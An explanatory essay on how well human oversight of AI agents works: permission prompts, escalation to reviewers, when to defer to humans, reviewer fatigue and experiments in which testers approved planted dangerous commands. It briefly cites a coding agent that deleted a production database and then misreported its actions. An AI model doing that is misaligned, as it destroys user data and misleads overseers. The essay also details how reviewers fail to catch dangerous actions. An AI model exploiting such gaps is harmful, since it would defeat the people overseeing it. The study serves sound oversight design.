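# Whether human oversight of AI agents stays effective as they become more capable

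## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works toward a goal by taking an action, reading the result and using it to choose the next action, sometimes for hours. Letting it do so without a human decision on each action is delegation. Delegation accounts for much of the appeal of agents, because nobody has to write out the steps beforehand, and for much of the risk, because an agent can take a wrong step that is hard or impossible to reverse and then build further steps on it.

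Human oversight is a person's ability to notice and understand what an agent does, and to correct it in time to matter. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight is deliberate work that someone must be assigned, trained and given time to do, and that it succeeds if harms become rarer or milder. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to an automated process is unlikely, by itself, to prevent harmful results.

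Suppose an online shop has 80,000 customer records, many of them duplicates, and its sales manager asks an AI agent to clean up the database. The agent searches for pairs of records that look like the same customer, merges them, deletes accounts that look inactive and writes a summary. It issues thousands of commands in the process, and might merge the records of two different people or delete an account the company still needs.

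### Five points at which a person can act

Before the agent starts, the manager can limit what it can do. She might give it a copy of the database in a sandbox (a restricted computing environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage), withhold the payments table, and disable permanent deletion. These limits work at any hour and however fast the agent acts, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. But they prevent only the problems somebody foresaw. Merging records is the agent's job, so access restrictions won't keep it from merging John Smith's record with that of his son, who has the same name and address. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to be flexible and to work without step-by-step instructions.

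She can also ask for a plan and approve it before any work begins, when misunderstandings are easiest to catch. If the plan includes deleting everyone who has bought nothing for two years, the manager may remember that some of those people hold five-year warranties. But she is only approving a description of the work. The agent may depart from it, or may follow it faithfully into a situation neither of them foresaw, such as a batch of old records with no purchase dates.

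She can oversee the agent more closely by approving individual actions. The agent pauses and shows a permission prompt, a message asking a person to approve one proposed action before it runs. Any such pause for a human decision is an interruption, whether the agent asks for it or the person forces it. Prompts can let her block a plainly destructive command. They work poorly against harm spread over many steps that each look fine, and they can't reveal omissions, because the agent never shows a prompt for a duplicate it overlooked. Thousands of prompts also cause approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests, most of them harmless. The company can use escalation, sending her only the actions that a rule or an automated reviewer (a separate AI model that allows or blocks proposed actions) has rated as risky, but then she depends on that rating.

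Alternatively, the manager lets the agent run, watches, and stops it if something looks wrong. Watching can reveal a pattern that no single prompt would show, such as a customer count falling much faster than the number of duplicates could explain. It fails when the manager can't keep up. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents producing intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. A single command can delete ten thousand rows before anyone can stop the agent, and stopping it doesn't by itself restore them.

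Finally, the manager can review the finished work by comparing totals, reading a sample of merged records and asking a colleague who knows the customers. This is the first point at which she can see the cumulative result. But it is too late to stop an irreversible action, and the account she reads of what happened may be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the technology site eWeek about a coding agent that wiped a production database and then misreported what it had done. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has little protection against such misreporting. She has more if she compares the summary with the raw log of commands or with a backup.

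Each of the five points has a gap that another can partly fill, so a sensible company would use several. For example, a backup and a ban on permanent deletion make a late review far more useful, because the reviewer can still undo the errors she finds.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates them by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process can't proceed without her, and on the loop if it runs by default and she may intervene.

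The manager is in the loop when she approves plans or answers permission prompts, and on the loop when she watches the agent and can stop it. Baum and Laux also count limits set beforehand and periodic review afterwards as being on the loop, since both shape how the system runs without being a necessary step in each decision. Final review puts her in the loop if the cleaned copy replaces the live database only once she signs, but on the loop if it goes live at midnight unless she objects, even though her screen may look the same in both cases.

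If the manager falls ill, the clean-up stalls when she is in the loop but carries on unsupervised when she is on the loop. Requiring her approval is probably safer for a rare, irreversible action, but it guarantees only that someone clicked "approve". Baum and Laux don't call it "oversight" when a person must approve every decision and does so without real judgement. They reserve the word for someone with the preparation and the position to monitor and intervene. Most other writers use it more broadly, but even then, a person's position in the process doesn't determine how well she can do the job.

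### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer needs more than a position in the process. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. That is, she can change the outcome, knows the relevant facts, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to do the job properly. Oversight of the clean-up can fail on any of these four conditions.

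The manager lacks causal power if the stop button closes the agent's window while the deletions the agent has already queued keep running on the server. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option", one that only seems to make a difference. The way an institution is set up can also leave an overseer without causal power. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

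Even with a working button, the manager may face a permission prompt that reads "merge record 40112 into record 7731". She can refuse, but she doesn't know whether the two records belong to one person. This is a failure of epistemic access, which, according to Gaube and colleagues, requires that the information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. A prompt that leaves out the names fails to make the information available. One that buries two different birth dates in forty lines of text makes them hard to notice. If the prompt shows both dates clearly and the manager mistakes the difference for a typing error, she has misinterpreted the information, and a better screen may not fix that.

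An overseer's self-control depends more on how the company arranges the work than on personal character. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. Our manager's mind would wander too after four hours of watching harmless merges. Although she has the power and the information to intervene, she could be distracted when she needs to act.

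Finally, she may have reasons not to look for problems. If her bonus depends on finishing the clean-up by Friday, every objection she raises puts the bonus at risk. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of a hiring manager who must also guard against unfair hiring, and whose two duties can conflict. An overseer could also act out of ill will, but divided loyalty is probably more common in an ordinary office.

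According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A manager whose stop button doesn't work therefore fails as a safeguard and is also the wrong person to hold responsible, regardless of her job description. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The manager needs to understand the agent only well enough for the risks of this task, and they leave open how much that is.

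### Counting what a reviewer catches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and halt it. An auditor can easily check that overseers have taken a training course and that the system has a stop button. But Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a system could pass such a checklist while the oversight did little to reduce risk. The alternative is to have people oversee the system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Although this is expensive and a result from one workplace may not apply to another, it directly measures how well the oversight works.

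The measurement needs three terms. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops. A false refusal is a good action that she blocks. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are wrong to begin with, before anyone reviews them. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 merges, of which 20 would combine two different people:

| | Manager blocks | Manager allows | Total |
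|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong merges | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Right merges | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate of wrong merges is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The manager's catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and she falsely refuses 49 of the 980 right merges, or 5%. Although these rates suggest a careful reviewer, fewer than one in four of her refusals (15 of 64) are correct. This is because the base rate is low. Right merges outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so refusing even 5% of them produces more refusals than there are wrong merges to catch. If the agent got 200 of the 1,000 merges wrong, the same manager, with the same skill and the same two rates, would block 150 wrong merges and 40 right ones, and almost four in five of her refusals would be correct.

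A catch rate means little without the rate of false refusals, because anyone can catch every error by refusing everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person distinguishes errors from correct actions and how readily they call something an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, uses the theory's terms for these, sensitivity and criterion. If our manager became more suspicious but no better at telling right merges from wrong ones, the standard version of the theory predicts that she could raise her catch rate from 75% to about 93%, but would refuse 20% of the right merges. She would stop three or four more wrong merges and block 147 more right ones.

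### Two tests of success

There are two natural ways to test whether the manager's review is worth having. The first is to check whether the manager and the agent together get better results than the agent alone. If they don't, the company would have done at least as well without the reviewer. The second is to check whether they do at least as well as the manager alone. If they don't, the company would have done better without the agent.

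In the table, the agent alone would have made 20 errors. With the manager's review there are 54: five wrong merges that she let through and 49 duplicates that she insisted on keeping. Her review fails the first test because it made the result less accurate than the agent's work alone. But if she had sorted the same 1,000 pairs by hand and got 80 wrong, it would pass the second test, because she and the agent together made fewer errors than she would have made alone.

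The reverse can happen with a weaker agent. Suppose it gets 150 of 1,000 pairs wrong, while a careful clerk working by hand would get 40 wrong. Reviewing the agent's proposals, the clerk stops 90 bad merges but also blocks 10 good ones, which leaves 70 errors. That is 80 fewer than the agent would make alone, but 30 more than the clerk would make by hand. The clerk may do worse as a reviewer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

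*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts each case by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision are right or wrong. This shows how a reviewer can do well on one test and badly on the other, since the two tests count different cases. The gain over the AI alone is the number of overrides that fix an error minus the number that replace a correct output with a wrong one, which is 15 minus 49 in the table. The gain over the unaided person is the number of cases where the AI's output corrects a mistaken person minus the number where it misleads a person who would have been right.

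Experiments suggest that the gap is common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that the combination beat people alone by about half a standard deviation on average. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, had found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. The better of the two is a harder standard than the AI alone, since the person outperformed the AI in some experiments. The experiments also cover many kinds of joint work besides catching an agent's errors. Still, they weaken the assumption that a person and an AI together must do better than either alone.

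All of these comparisons depend on what counts as an error and how heavily each error is weighted. The table gives a leftover duplicate the same weight as a wrong merge, which few companies would accept. A duplicate means a customer gets an extra catalogue in the post, while a wrong merge may show one customer another's orders. If a wrong merge is ten times as bad, the agent alone does 200 units of damage and the agent with the manager does 99. With this weighting, the manager comfortably passes the first test, which she failed on accuracy, even though her work is the same.

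## When is it worth interrupting an agent for human review?

Weighing errors by the damage they do also helps a company decide whether a person should review an action before it runs. Every review takes time, but it prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the reviewer notices. For a single proposed action, the company can compare the cost of the reviewer's time with the money the review can be expected to save by preventing harm.

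### A rule for one action

Suppose an agent proposes a command on a company's server. Let *p* be the chance that the command is harmful and *H* the harm it would do. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate and *a* her false-refusal rate. Each review costs *k*, mostly for her time. A good command is worth *V*, which the company loses if she blocks it.

Without review, the company can expect to lose p·H to harm and gain (1 − p)·V in useful work. With review, harmful commands get through only when she misses them, so the expected harm falls to p·(1 − c)·H. The expected value of the useful work also falls, to (1 − p)·(1 − a)·V, and the company pays k whatever she decides. Comparing the two cases gives a condition. Review pays when

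p·c·H > k + (1 − p)·a·V

The left side is the harm that review prevents on average. The right side is the reviewer's time plus the good work she blocks.

In this illustrative example, the harm costs $50,000, a review costs $1 (a minute of someone who costs $60 an hour), and a good action is worth $5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, which I use as the catch rate. The same article reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 3% of permission prompts. That figure can stand in for the false-refusal rate, though it is probably a little too high, since some of those refusals must have been right.

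| Chance of harm | Harm prevented, on average | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6.80 | $1.15 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.68 | $1.15 | No |

Review breaks even when the chance of harm is about 1 in 5,900. That threshold depends heavily on the share of harmful commands the reviewer catches. If she caught 75% instead of 13.6%, review would be worth its cost down to a chance of about 1 in 33,000. If she caught none, it would never be worth its cost, even with millions at stake. High stakes therefore justify review only if it catches harmful commands, and when it catches few, the company may do better to spend the money on a backup, which lowers H.

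A company that fixes a reliability target in advance will do the opposite and send more cases to a bad reviewer. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests rules for deploying agents in businesses, first assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time, then lowered that to 80%. The average share of cases sent to a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Because reviewed cases were now wrong more often, the agent could handle alone only the cases it was most likely to get right. In 311 of 496 configurations it handled none alone, so the company met its target only by not deploying the agent.

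The probability of harm, p, is the least certain number in the rule. Nobody can tell by looking at a command whether that probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and a company would need thousands of records of similar actions to estimate it. In practice, developers sort actions into broad classes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by reversibility and impact, blocking some, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. Anthropic lets file reads and text searches in Claude Code skip review because they can't change anything. H is close to zero for those actions, although a file read can still lead to harm if the agent later sends the contents somewhere.

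### How the setting changes the terms

Reversibility mainly affects H, which should count only the harm that remains after someone has undone what they can. Anthropic uses a severity scale that reflects this. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A good backup might reduce the harm from the deletion from $50,000 to an hour's work. If that hour is worth $100, a review with a 13.6% catch rate would cost more than the harm it prevented on average, even if 1 command in 20 were harmful.

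The time available for review affects both c and k. A reviewer with ten seconds will miss things she would catch in ten minutes, but making the agent wait can also cause harm. When checking is easy, because a test can confirm the result or a payment's amount and payee fit on one line, c rises and k falls.

The harm may fall on someone other than the company that pays for the review. Suppose customers bear nine-tenths of the $50,000 harm. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, a review costs $1.15 and is worth $6.80 to society but only $0.68 to the company, so a company counting only its own losses would skip it. This is an argument for setting some review requirements through regulation or liability instead of leaving them to whoever runs the agent.

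| Setting | Can someone undo the action? | Time to intervene | Ease of checking | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Usually, if copies exist | Minutes or more | Tests help, but long changes are hard to read | The company and its users |
| Email | No, once it is sent | Ample before sending | Easy to read, though context matters | Sender and recipient |
| Payments | Sometimes, slowly | Until the money moves | Amount is easy, fraud is hard | Usually the payer |
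| Medicine | Often not | Seconds to days | Needs an expert, and the truth may emerge late | The patient |
| Driving | No | Seconds or less | Needs constant attention to the road | Passengers and other road users |

Important emails are good candidates for human review before sending, because reading a draft takes a minute, a delay usually does little harm, and nobody can recall the message afterwards. Driving has even higher stakes, but a car can't stop in traffic to ask permission for each turn of the wheel. Approving individual actions would catch almost no errors there, so driving needs other safeguards. Medicine includes both kinds of decision. A radiologist can look at a scan again tomorrow, but a change to a ventilator may not be able to wait.

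### Asking as one of the agent's options

The idea that software should weigh an interruption like any other action predates today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Its test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that examined the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then drafted the appointment, asked her whether she wanted one, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value for her.

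Suppose that drafting an appointment scores 4 points if she wants it and loses 4 if she doesn't. Asking first scores 3 if she wants the appointment, slightly less than drafting it immediately because of the delay, and loses 1 if she doesn't. Doing nothing scores zero. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the appointment is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 75%, and draft the appointment without asking if it is higher.

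The two thresholds depend on the user's attention. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. The same is true of an unwanted question. If an unwanted question loses 2 points instead of 1, asking is the best option only between 40% and 67%. Horvitz also found that people looked at longer messages for longer before they wanted help, so he had LookOut wait longer before offering help with them. So in the rule for reviewing an action, k depends partly on when the agent asks.

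Agents need to know both what the user wants, which LookOut asked, and whether an action is acceptable, which a permission prompt asks. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents estimated how much an answer would improve their final choice, and asked only if that improvement outweighed the user's effort in answering. The agents worked on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative, such as asking whenever the agent's confidence fell below a set level. A fixed confidence level doesn't account for the stakes, so it treats a doubtful guess about an animal like a doubtful diagnosis. But the method relies on the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

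Some actions also need permission regardless of their expected utility. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adapts Horvitz's scheme to current agents, which can stay silent, ask, assist or act. It rules out acting on external systems when the agent doesn't know whether it is authorised, though the agent may still ask for authorisation.

### Learning which cases to hand over

Horvitz could assume that the user knew the answer, because the question was what she wanted. A reviewer judging a scan or a server command may not know it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces work on when a model should decline to decide back to a 1970 paper by Chow. The early work largely left out whether the reviewer would know the answer. It gave every refusal the same fixed penalty, so the model handed over the cases where its confidence was lowest.

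In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the errors of the person who receives it. They called this approach "learning to defer", because the model learns which cases to hand to a person. They imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on a rare form without pigment. Under the older approach, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. Mozannar and Sontag show that, in the simplest setting, where all errors count equally and asking the expert carries no penalty, the model should hand over a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

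For an agent, this means the catch rate depends on both the reviewer and the case. The sales manager from the online shop may not know whether a server command is safe, but she may see at once that two customers called John Smith are father and son. The agent should send her the customer case, even if the server command is riskier, and send the command to an engineer.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on who makes the final decision. A reviewer who answers a permission prompt can only veto an action, so her mistakes waste good work or let through harm that would have happened anyway, whereas one who replaces the machine's answer with her own can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For the second case, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that review is worthwhile only if the machine's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's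 own error rate plus the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If 2% of the fields on a form are still wrong after review, and a review costs a hundredth of what an error does, the machine's chance of error must exceed 3% to justify review, and below 2% review isn't justified however large the loss from an error.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a similar rule on forecasts of whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. The test assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having a person review a forecast, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, the two kinds of forecast therefore need different thresholds for review. A person should check a forecast of safe water when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a forecast of warm water only when that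 chance is above 33%.

They then built an estimator that combined six signals of a likely error. It was slightly better than the forecasting model's own confidence at ranking forecasts from most to least likely to be wrong. But it led to worse decisions, with a daily loss equivalent to 0.567 reviews, against 0.416 for the simple confidence rule, and it triggered human review on 44% of days instead of 31%. The decision about a "safe" forecast depends on whether its risk is above or below 1%, and the estimator had only 1,195 examples to learn such small probabilities from. They would be harder to estimate for an agent whose dangerous actions are rarer still.

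### When actions and agents add up

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that the average harm of an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because agents build on their earlier steps. In one of its examples, the expected direct harm per action is only a third of the cost of a review, so no action would merit review on its own. But when errors spread, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The exact share depends on how fast errors spread, which few companies will have measured. Even so, it makes sense to focus reviews on steps that many others depend on, such as the agent's choice of how to recognise a duplicate customer.

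A review can also delay everything else in the reviewer's queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts that delay as part of the review's cost, so an action must be riskier to justify a review. The $1 review in the example might cost $7 on a busy afternoon, and then even an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm wouldn't be worth reviewing.

The decision to interrupt changes again when one person supervises several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that each lack some information and can search for it, ask the shared human, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, answering and waiting. Wang and colleagues proved that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is always best, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. They also found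 that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. Their own method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other, reduced these penalties by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules across 864 simulated cases. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, however many questions she has already answered.

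### When the reviewer tires

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system to account for an expert's workload when handing over images to classify. They simulated experts who improve as they warm up and then decline with each case they handle. The system was more accurate than systems that ignored fatigue on all four of their image collections.

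Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to people approving the actions of a coding agent. In Turan's model, the reviewer's reliability r, meaning her chance of stopping a dangerous action that reaches her, is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of actions sent to the reviewer so far, and C is her capacity. With C = 25, she judges the first 25 actions perfectly. Each further action lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th action and stays there.

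Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which were labeled as needing approval or as actions that should never run. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score, and those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, the share of actions that reach her. The last two columns below show the share of dangerous actions that got through.

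| Reviewer's capacity C | Best escalation rate | Harm getting through at the best rate | Harm getting through if she sees everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. The reviewer takes actions in the order they arrive, so harmless ones early on use up attention she could have given to dangerous ones later. This loss outweighs the benefit of reviewing every action, even though an exhausted reviewer still stops 20% of the dangerous actions she sees and those that skip review are never stopped.

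Suppose she has done 25 reviews and at least 39 more are on the way. By the formula, she would review an extra action now with 98% reliability, but her reliability on each of the next 39 would drop by two points, a total loss of 78 points. Sending her the extra action therefore reduces harm only if it is at least about four-fifths as likely to be dangerous as the ones after it. Going from 64% to 100% adds the actions with the lowest risk scores, and many of those will fall below that threshold.

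If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, extra reviews at the end of the day could waste her time but, in this model, could never let more harm through. An agent usually can't put its actions in that order, because it chooses later actions only after seeing the results of earlier ones. A company can still limit the reviewers' load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

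Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real people, and the best escalation rate depends on that curve. A fresh reviewer in the model makes no mistakes, while the testers behind the 13.6% figure missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. If real reviewers start out poor and decline only slightly, extra prompts do less damage to later reviews and the best rate moves closer to 100%. The 125 actions are a small, deliberately difficult set, all from coding. The results support the claim that more review can make an agent less safe, but they don't give a rate a company could copy.

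The labels are uncertain too, because they reflect one person's judgement. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance), and they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than simulated ones. But if they differ this much, two careful people could apply the same rule to the same command and reach different decisions about whether to interrupt the agent, because they disagree about what counts as harm.

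## Do people catch dangerous actions when they approve each one?

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier examples comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Just 143 testers refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

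In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the reverse happened. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would therefore raise the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. With so few catches, the true share that testers would catch could plausibly be as high as 11%, but even then the combined catch rate would be only about 90%.

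Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains little of the overall result, because about five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it.

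### What a high approval rate shows

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93%. *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, interpreted the 93% as an admission that human approval wasn't working as a meaningful safeguard.

People may be approving commands without checking them, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and someone who never reads a prompt approves 100%. A 97% rate could come from a careful person who dislikes 3% of the agent's suggestions, or from a careless one who occasionally clicks the wrong button. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, which is possible when researchers plant the dangerous commands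 themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more carefully than single commands, which is probably true. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because they want a different design, without seeing any danger in it.

Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence. They start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules are so broad that they allow almost anything, such as a rule approving every Python program. A dangerous command in such a session may run without anyone reviewing it.

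Some of these users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Anthropic acknowledges that this only works if they notice when the agent goes off course.

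*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by agents. Their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviewing experience. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience more than the calendar date, and the changes didn't get shorter. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general. But they may have learned, correctly, which kinds of agent-written changes they could trust. A rising approval rate, like a high one, doesn't show how many of the approved changes were bad.

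### How far the experiment generalises

The testers had less to lose than a developer at work, because they were using a vendor's test machine and not working on their own projects. A command that would ruin a developer's laptop would be at worst a nuisance there. The testers probably also wanted to finish, so some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

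Anthropic was also defending a product decision, since the article announced that auto mode would become the default. The article supported this decision with the experiment and with favourable production and red-team results. It does not report how often the testers or auto mode wrongly refused safe actions in the experiment. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment is compatible with that, since it suggests that few people review so carefully.

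Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, agreed on his blog that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for independent confirmation that it resists instructions hidden in web pages and files, which is a separate claim from the one about human reviewers. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, but three independent tests are similar to it.

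In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The one they allowed most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them approved. They blocked 68% of the other six.

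In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players of a browser game approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an office agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Test | Reviewers | Share of actions that were wrong | Catch rate | False refusals |
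|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people outside software | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters | Players, about 409,000 decisions | About 34% | About 66% | 45% for one routine clean-up command |

People caught three to five times as many wrong actions in the independent tests as in Anthropic's, though they still let through about a third or more. One likely reason they caught more is that wrong actions were common in the independent tests. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Wauters's players also knew they were looking for threats.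 Real work is closer to Anthropic's experiment, because dangerous commands are rare and arrive without warning, so the higher catch rates are probably too optimistic. Anthropic's 13.6% may be too low for developers guarding their own files, because they have more reason to care about dangerous commands than the participants did.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

What people usually call approval fatigue includes at least two processes, habituation and fatigue in the strict sense. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps appearing and always looks the same, and changing its appearance can restore the response. Fatigue is a loss of capacity through effort, and rest restores it. A reviewer may also be able to check an action but decide that it isn't worth her time, which is rational neglect. Or the prompt may not show what the action will do, so that even a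 rested and motivated reviewer can't judge it.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the first three explanations equally well. A tester who had just approved 50 harmless prompts may have stopped noticing them, grown tired, or reasonably inferred that the next one would be harmless too.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations in a 2017 study of hospital software. Among 112 primary care clinicians, each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. If they were gradually becoming desensitised, their response to newly introduced alerts should have declined over time, but it didn't. This suggests that workload and uninformative repetition mattered more than gradual desensitisation, at least for those alerts.

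Neglecting to read approval prompts can be rational when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes a developer 20 seconds, or 33 cents of her time at $60 an hour, and catches half of all dangerous commands. If a dangerous command would cost her $1,000, reading is worthwhile only if more than about 1 command in 1,500 is dangerous. Below that rate, skipping it is in her own interest. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about security advice in general in his 2009 paper *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*.

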